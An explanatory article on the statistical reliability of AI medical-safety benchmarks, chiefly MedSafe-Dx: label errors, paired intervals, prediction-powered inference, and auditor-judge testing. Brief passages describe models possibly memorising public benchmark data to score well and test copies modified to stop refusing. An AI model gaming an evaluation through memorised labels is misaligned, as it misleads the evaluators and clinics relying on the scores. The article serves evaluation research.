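Two good benchmarks can correlate weakly because "bias" and "privacy" each cover many different behaviours, and a model can be good at one and poor at another. Khan and Hadfield-Menell found that agreement between benchmarks depends on the kind of harm. The average correlation was 0.84 for fraud, which is probably easier to define consistently, but 0.39 for hate and harassment and 0.29 for privacy. Someone choosing a model for a service that handles personal data would therefore learn little from the model's rank on a single privacy benchmark.

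### When a difference in rank is real

Any ranking puts one model first, even if all the models are equally good. To judge whether a difference is real, an evaluator has to estimate how much it would vary with a different set of cases.

Claude Opus 5.5 scored 73.5 on MedSafe-Dx, with a 95% interval of 69.5 to 77.3, and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 71.1, with an interval of 66.0 to 75.9. The intervals overlap, but checking for overlap is a crude test because both models answered the same 900 cases. A sample with many difficult patients lowers both scores and may leave the difference between them unchanged. A paired interval accounts for this. The evaluator draws 900 cases at random from the test set, with repeats allowed, and calculates the difference between the two models' scores on that draw. After 2,000 draws, the middle 95% of the differences form the interval. Its margin is about 4.4 points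 either way, compared with about 6.3 if the two scores varied independently.

Even so, the difference between Opus and Fable is 2.4 points, with an interval of −1.7 to 7.0, which includes zero. The intervals for the other nine pairs among the top five models (Opus, Fable, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) also include zero. Van Oyen writes that any of the five could plausibly have come first on other cases. This doesn't mean the five are equally good. Opus is probably better than Gemini, for example, but the interval for that pair runs from −0.1 to 10.5, so the evidence falls just short of the usual standard.

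Cortico finds that 140 of the 190 possible pairs differ by more than chance would explain. With so many comparisons, about ten would pass this test even if all 20 models were equally good. Only three of the 19 pairs of adjacent models pass, so a one-place difference in rank is weak evidence that one model is better. The count of 140 also depends on keeping the diseases fixed and varying only the patients. When Cortico resampled the diseases too, the interval for Opus widened to 56.6–87.3, and only 86 pairs passed. The wider interval is more relevant to a clinic, which will see diseases that the benchmark doesn't contain.

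Model ranks can vary between samples of cases. In an earlier round of Cortico's testing, under almost the same labeling rules as the October board, gpt-oss-120b came third of seven models on 204 scored cases. On the 900 October cases, it came fifth of the same seven. Chance may not be the only reason, because the two samples contained different mixes of diseases.

These intervals don't account for errors or disputes in the labels, because every draw uses the labels as they are. On the October board, first place depends on the labels of 25 patients with pancreatic cancer. They are labeled urgent because Cortico counts a two-week cancer referral as an escalation. GPT-6.1 Sol missed 11 of these patients, out of 13 misses in total, and GPT-6 Astra missed 11, out of 14. Opus 5.5 missed none. In a benchmark of same-day emergencies, there would be no reason to label these patients urgent. Without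 them, Sol would score about 76, Astra about 75 and Opus about 73, according to a rough calculation from Cortico's counts.

A different choice, leaving out 16 patients with sarcoidosis (an inflammatory disease) or cluster headache, would help Opus because all 12 of its misses were among them. Those patients count as urgent only because a warning sign triggered one of Cortico's rules.

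## When metadata labels are good enough, and how to check them

The case for metadata labels has four premises:

1. The rule that produces them is open and repeatable.
2. Its errors average out over many cases.
3. A benchmark only has to put models in the right order.
4. Experts are costly, and they disagree.

All four are partly true, but there is an objection to each that limits what the labels can support.

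### The objections

The strongest point in favour of metadata labels is their openness. Cortico could trace most of its wrong labels to a cause because the labelling rule and the data were open to inspection. But models can also learn from open data. Cortico found that a program with no medical knowledge names the true disease in 97.5% of cases just by looking up the most similar patient in the public DDXPlus data. A model trained on those data might do the same.

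To test how much such knowledge helps, Cortico scored a simple statistical program that uses only how often each finding occurs with each disease in DDXPlus. On the 150 audited cases, the program scored 41.7, higher than all seven models tested. On the 900 October cases, it scored only 12.8, lower than 18 of the 20 models. The dataset's statistics therefore don't explain the top scores, although some models may still have memorised individual patients.

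Random errors average out as a builder adds cases, but a systematic error stays the same size. Merad, Martinon and Raki (2026), in *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference*, give an example in which an AI judge, rather than a rule, assigns the labels. Experts marked 52.5% of the 568 conversations in the R-Judge benchmark as showing risky behaviour by an AI assistant, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked 65.5%. The 95% interval around the judge's figure extends about 4 points either way, so it excludes the experts' figure. With a hundred times as many conversations, the interval would shrink to 0.4 points either way but still be centred 13 points too high.

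Metadata labels can't be relied on to rank models correctly when their errors favour some models over others, as happens when a model makes the same mistakes as the labels. Even a correct ranking doesn't show whether the top model is safe enough for a clinic to use. Techcouver reports that Cortico calls MedSafe-Dx a comparative safety test, not evidence that any model is ready for deployment.

Having experts check a sample takes far less time than having them label everything. Three physicians who each spend five minutes per case need 75 hours in total for 300 cases, compared with about 27,500 hours for all the adults in the DDXPlus test data. Disagreement among experts is also a weak reason to prefer a rule, because a rule assigns one of the disputed labels without resolving the disagreement or recording it. And in Cortico's audit, only 2 of the 37 label disputes were due to real ambiguity.

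### Uses that survive the objections

Metadata labels are good enough for finding gross failures. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, missed 316 of the 640 serious cases in October, too many for any plausible correction of the labels to make it look safe. Even if a quarter of the labels were wrong and all 160 wrong labels had counted as misses, the model would still have missed 156 of the remaining 480 cases, or about a third.

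Metadata labels also work fairly well for tracking one model over time, because each version is scored on the same cases with the same wrong labels. The settings also have to stay the same between versions. If 10% of the labels are wrong at random, a true improvement of 5 points shows up as 4. The comparison can mislead if an update changes how the model handles the mislabeled patients in particular. For example, a version that began to escalate anaemia patients with black stools would have lost points under the old labels. An expert can catch this by reading the cases where the two versions gave different answers.

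Absolute safety rates are much less reliable. Claude Opus 5.5 missed 12 of the 640 serious patients in October, or 1.9%. But when Cortico validated its new labels, AI reviewers recommended escalating 5 of 111 patients from the benign group. At that rate, about 12 of the 260 patients labeled benign in the October run also need escalation, and if Opus escalated none of them, it missed about twice as many patients as reported. The miss rate also wouldn't apply to a clinic, because serious diseases are 4 to 16 times as common in DDXPlus as in published figures for primary care.

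Close rankings are also unreliable. The top five models in October were too close to separate, even assuming every label was correct.

### How Cortico rebuilt its labels

To build the October rules, which also use the patient's symptoms and history, Cortico first sorted the 49 diseases into 21 dangerous, 13 moderate and 15 benign ones. It started from the DDXPlus severity rating and moved a disease up if research on missed diagnoses identified it as especially harmful, but no source could move a disease down.

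The next rules use warning signs. Black stools or vomited blood make any case serious, as does coughing up blood if the patient is 40 or older or has a risk factor for tuberculosis. A dangerous disease that appears only on the list from DXA, the diagnosis engine, counts if DXA gives it at least a 10% probability and the patient has at least one of its main features. With these rules, the case of the anaemia patient with black stools becomes serious, and epiglottitis no longer counts as a danger for a laryngitis patient without airway symptoms.

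Cortico let a rule change a label only if a program could apply it to the recorded data, Cortico stated why the original label was wrong, and a published source supported the change. It set aside cases that failed these conditions, so no model gains or loses points on them. Cortico rejected several plausible rules because only one or two audited cases supported them or because the data lacked the finding they needed. One of these rules would have escalated patients over 50 with a new headache at the temples, a possible sign of an inflamed artery that can cause blindness.

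Four AI reviewers then read the source behind every rule, which led to changes in 12 of the 24 rules. Eight became narrower and four got a better citation. The largest change was to the rule for chest pain in patients aged 65 or over. That rule relied on the HEART score, which estimates the risk of a heart attack, but age alone earns only 2 points, low enough for a patient to go home. The revised rule requires 4 points from the patient's history. None of these changes affected an audited case, so the audit alone would not have exposed the faults.

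### Two rounds of validation

A rule that fits the cases its author studied may fail on others. On the 150 audited cases, the new labels matched the reference in 123 of the 124 decided cases that the rules kept, as expected, because Cortico had designed the rules around those cases. For a fair test, it froze the rules, wrote down its pass marks, and then drew 250 patients whose cases nobody had read. Two AI reviewers judged the cases without seeing the labels or the rules. Nobody could change a rule during a review, and Cortico had to remove any group of cases that failed from the benchmark before the next draw.

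| Criterion | Pass mark | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels that match the reviewers' verdict | 90% | 92.3% (181 of 196) | 96.6% (196 of 203) |
| Serious cases escalated, in each group | 92% | **60.0%** in the worst group | 97.5% in the worst group |
| Benign cases kept routine | 85% | 94.6% | 96.4% |
| Agreement on each rule with at least five cases | 80% | All 12 rules passed | **One of 10 failed** (7 of 9 cases) |
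| Agreement between the reviewers (kappa) | 0.6 | **0.552** | 0.700 |
| Full-miss penalties that were justified | 75% | **73.4%** | 84.3% |
| Penalty points given for unsafe answers | 65% | 65.2% | 74.7% |

(Bold marks a failure. Cortico counts the second and third rows as one criterion.)

The first round shows why each group needs its own pass mark. Overall agreement passed at 92.3%, but 20 patients with benign diseases counted as serious only because of DXA's list, and the reviewers judged 8 of them to be routine. This group also accounted for 62 of the 88 disputed full-miss penalties.

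Cortico excluded the whole group instead of writing a narrower rule to separate those 8 from the other 12, because that would have meant fitting the rule to 20 cases. When it recalculated the first round without the group, agreement rose to 96.0%. Nearly all of the improvement between the rounds therefore came from scoring fewer kinds of patient rather than from better labels.

The rule that failed in the second round classified a case as serious if the patient might be pregnant and was faint or breathless. The reviewers disagreed with it on two young women with heavy periods, who they thought needed only ordinary checks. Cortico removed the rule.

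The test of individual rules is weak evidence for or against any one rule because it uses so few cases. A rule that is right 90% of the time would match the reviewers in 7 or fewer of 9 cases about 23% of the time. A rule that is right only 80% of the time would match them in 5 out of 5 cases about a third of the time. The overall agreement figure is more precise, with a 95% interval of 93.1% to 98.3%, but it measures agreement with two AI models that also appear in the ranking.

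Cortico recorded the results of both rounds on the same day, September 27, which would hardly have been possible with a panel of physicians. It also sent the ratings to its clinical advisors that day. The October 1 methodology lists the advisors' review as in progress. Neither Van Oyen's October 13 article nor the leaderboard as of November reports a result, so the labels still lack a published check by clinicians.

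### The price of setting cases aside

Cortico writes on its leaderboard page that it excludes contentious cases "to put consensus in scoring ahead of breadth". The rules exclude 26,526 of the 109,938 adults (24%), including 80% of those with bronchitis and 97% of those with localized swelling.

Scoring only the kept cases makes the models look safer than they are. The two strongest models in the audit gave unsafe answers two to four times as often on set-aside cases as on kept ones. Across all seven models, 27.0% of answers were unsafe on set-aside cases, compared with 14.8% on kept ones. If these rates held for all adults in the test data, about 18% of answers would be unsafe.

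The term "contentious" is also misleading for many of these patients. In the second round, the AI reviewers reached a verdict on all 46 set-aside cases and escalated 83% of them. Across both rounds, they escalated 11 of 12 patients with a new HIV infection, a disease that Cortico excludes entirely because the recorded data contain nothing that could reliably trigger a rule. The reviewers could usually decide whether to escalate such patients, but nobody had found a rule that would produce the same decisions. Physicians may be less sure, but if they aren't, a panel of them could label many of the cases that the rules have to leave out.

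### Correcting a large set with a small expert sample

A builder doesn't have to choose between a large set of cheap labels and a small set of good ones. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a way to combine them. They developed it for scientists who have many machine predictions and few measurements, and its simplest form is the "difference estimator" long used in survey sampling. It works for metadata labels too:

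corrected failure rate = metadata rate on all cases + (expert rate − metadata rate on the sample)

Suppose a model fails on 18% of 10,000 cases according to metadata labels. Experts then judge 300 more cases, drawn at random from the same source. The model fails on 20% of these by the experts' labels and on 21% by the metadata labels. The corrected rate is 18% + (20% − 21%) = 17%.

The experts' figure of 20% is less accurate because the 300 cases in their sample happen to be slightly harder than usual. The model fails on 21% of those cases according to the metadata labels, but on only 18% of the large set of 10,000. The correction uses the sample only to estimate how much the metadata labels overstate the failure rate, which is about 1 point, and subtracts that from the 18%.

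How precise the result is depends on how often the two verdicts differ. If they differ on 3% of the sample, that is 9 cases, 6 that only the metadata labels count as failures and 3 that only the experts do. The difference between the verdicts then has a variance of 0.03 − 0.01² = 0.0299, and the metadata verdicts have one of 0.18 × 0.82 = 0.1476. The standard error is:

√(0.0299 / 300 + 0.1476 / 10,000) = 1.1 percentage points

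The standard error from the experts' verdicts alone is √(0.2 × 0.8 / 300) = 2.3 points. Without the metadata labels, an evaluator would need about 1,400 expert-labeled cases to match the precision of these 300 combined with the metadata labels.

Worse metadata labels don't bias the result, but they do make it less precise. Suppose that the verdicts differ on 18% of the sample and that the metadata failure rate there is 26%:

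| | Verdicts differ on 3% | Verdicts differ on 18% |
|---|---|---|
| Failures by metadata labels only | 6 | 36 |
| Failures by expert labels only | 3 | 18 |
| Standard error, experts alone | 2.3 points | 2.3 points |
| Standard error, corrected rate | 1.1 points | 2.5 points |
| Standard error, corrected rate with the best weight | 1.0 point | 2.0 points |

In the second column, using the 10,000 metadata labels is slightly worse than ignoring them. The last row applies the method from *PPI++* (2023), which uses the data to choose a weight between 0 and 1 for the metadata labels. The best weight in the second column is about 0.44. According to *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), the estimate is unbiased for any weight fixed in advance, even if the weighted labels are biased. With enough expert labels, the weighted estimate is never less precise than one based on the expert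 labels alone.

Labels as poor as the ones Cortico audited, which differed from the reference in 26% of decided cases, would have helped little. If a model has only two possible answers, changing the label always changes the verdict on its answer, so the verdicts would also differ 26% of the time. At a failure rate of 20%, the unweighted correction would then be less precise than using the expert labels alone.

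The problem is harder when failures are rare, as they often are in safety testing. If a model fails on 2% of cases, the variance of the experts' verdicts is only about 0.02. Metadata labels that are wrong for 3% of cases, an excellent error rate by the standards of most benchmarks, would then add more noise than they remove unless the evaluator gave them less weight.

Even the best weighting can reduce the number of expert labels needed only so far. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) cites an earlier result that if an AI judge is only as accurate as the model it scores, a correction can at best halve that number. The same limit applies to metadata labels whose errors are independent of the model's, so metadata labels help least with the strongest models. If the metadata labels and the model are each wrong 5% of the time, adding metadata labels to 100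 expert labels is worth at most as much as having about 180 expert labels.

Merad and colleagues tested the method on R-Judge by hiding all but 100 of the expert labels, and repeated this 1,000 times. Combining the 100 labels with the AI judge's verdicts on the other 468 conversations gave estimates as precise as 143 to 157 expert labels would give alone. The intervals also contained the true rate as often as they should, despite the judge's 13-point bias. The best variant divided the conversations into five subject areas and corrected each one separately, using more expert labels where the judge's verdicts varied most. Saving about a third of the expert labels is useful but modest, and is probably more typical of real labels than the results in the first column of the table.

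The sample has to come from the same population as the large set. Merad and colleagues say evaluators violate this assumption more often than any other, typically by reusing expert labels from an earlier collection. For MedSafe-Dx, a sample of kept cases could correct the score only for kept cases, so the physicians would have to judge some of the set-aside patients as well. Merad and colleagues advise at least 50 expert labels for each group that receives its own correction. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) explains how to plan the number in advance. In the first example, a standard error of 1 point would take about 350 expert-labeled cases with the metadata labels, or 1,600 without them. A builder who plans as if the metadata labels were expert labels will choose too small a sample.

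The method corrects the metadata labels towards the experts' verdicts, so any mistake the experts share remains in the result. Merad and colleagues list disagreement among experts as an unsolved problem.

For ranking models, expert labels on cases have an advantage over expert verdicts on answers because the same 300 labels can correct the score of every model, including those released later. Comparing two models can require even fewer labels. When both give the same answer to a case, they are both right or both wrong, so the case doesn't affect the difference in their accuracy. If two models answer 900 cases and differ on 100, experts need to label only those 100 to establish which model was right more often across all 900.

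### Comparing models without any labels

Sometimes there are neither metadata labels nor experts' labels. In *When No Benchmark Exists*, Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) consider a Norwegian public agency that wants to compare language models for advising citizens but can find no Norwegian safety benchmark. They propose a fixed test in which one AI model, the auditor, plays the user in a set of written scenarios. The tested model replies, and a third model, the judge, grades the conversation from 0 (a critical failure) to 4.

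Without correct answers, nobody can measure how accurate these grades are. Gautam and colleagues replace that measurement with three checks:

1. The test should separate a normal model from a copy modified to stop refusing requests. With sufficiently capable judges and auditors, a normal model's run scored higher than a modified one's in 89% to 100% of pairings.
2. The tested model should affect the score more than the choice of auditor or judge. After accounting for the other two factors, the tested model explained 52% of the remaining variation, the auditor 28% and the judge 25%. (These shares needn't add up to 100%.)
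3. The score should be stable when the test is repeated. For normal models, a single run differed from the ten-run average by 8.3 points out of 100 on average, and nine runs differed by 0.9. The second figure is flattering, because the nine runs came from the same ten.

Gautam and colleagues also applied these checks to Petri, an auditing tool from Anthropic that grades conversations on 38 scales. The scale for "concerning" behaviour passed all three. The scale for bizarre behaviour failed because its scores, though they varied mainly with the tested model as they should, did not reliably distinguish normal models from modified ones.

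Passing these checks shows that a score responds to the model's behaviour and isn't mostly noise, but not that it measures safety, as Gautam and colleagues say. A medical test that only counted how often a model sends patients to hospital would separate a cautious model from a reckless one, depend mainly on the model and give stable results. Yet it would give the top rank to a program that escalates every patient. Wrong metadata labels could also pass. A fixed rule involves no judge and gives the same result every time, so only the first check could expose the errors. Even that check could miss them, because labels that are wrong for a quarter of patients would still distinguish a careful model from one that never escalates.

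The choice of auditor, the model that plays the user, also matters a great deal. With GPT-5 in that role, all the normal models scored so low that their scores barely differed. A weak judge can underrate failures. Of the failures that GPT-5 considered severe, the smallest judge, with 4 billion parameters, rated 44% as minor or as no failure at all.

In a trial with 36 Norwegian scenarios, the largest Borealis model scored 43.7 and the largest Gemma 3 model scored 37.6. Borealis had fewer critical failures overall (15.3% against 22.8%) but more in the scenarios about the Norwegian language. The agency could reasonably conclude that Borealis did better on this test, but not that it is safe, since it passed only 21.7% of the scenarios. These results are useful to an agency with no other evidence, and a few hundred expert verdicts would add information that the three checks can't provide.

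### What a benchmark should disclose

Gautam and colleagues want every comparative score to come with a description of the test, the models that served as auditor and judge, the uncertainty, and a list of claims that the score doesn't support. Barrios and Barrios's Benchmark Card adds measurements of whether a model could guess the labels. Neither covers how often the labels are wrong. The table lists what a reader needs to know about label errors. It uses Cortico's October benchmark as an example because that benchmark discloses more than most.

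| What to disclose | MedSafe-Dx, October 2026 |
|---|---|
| What the label means | The patient needs more than routine care at this visit |
| Who judged each case | Nobody; fixed rules use the disease, symptoms and history |
| Disputed labels in each group | Serious by disease: 5 of 109; serious by rule: 2 of 150; benign: 5 of 111 |
| Who made the reference | Two AI models, both in the ranking; clinicians' review unfinished |
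| Cases left out | 24% of adults, with 27.0% of answers unsafe against 14.8% on kept cases |
| Where the penalties come from | Triage research that tolerates about 5% missed emergencies and 35% over-escalation, hence 7 to 1 |
| Ranking of the same answers under the old and new labels | Not reported |
| Unsupported uses | Any clinical use |

The disputed labels should appear by group because an overall rate can hide a bad one, as it did in Cortico's first round.

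Publishing the expert label for each case lets outsiders correct the scores of new models, but it also lets developers train on the labels. A benchmark builder can publish most of the labels and keep a random subset private to check whether models do suspiciously well on the published cases.
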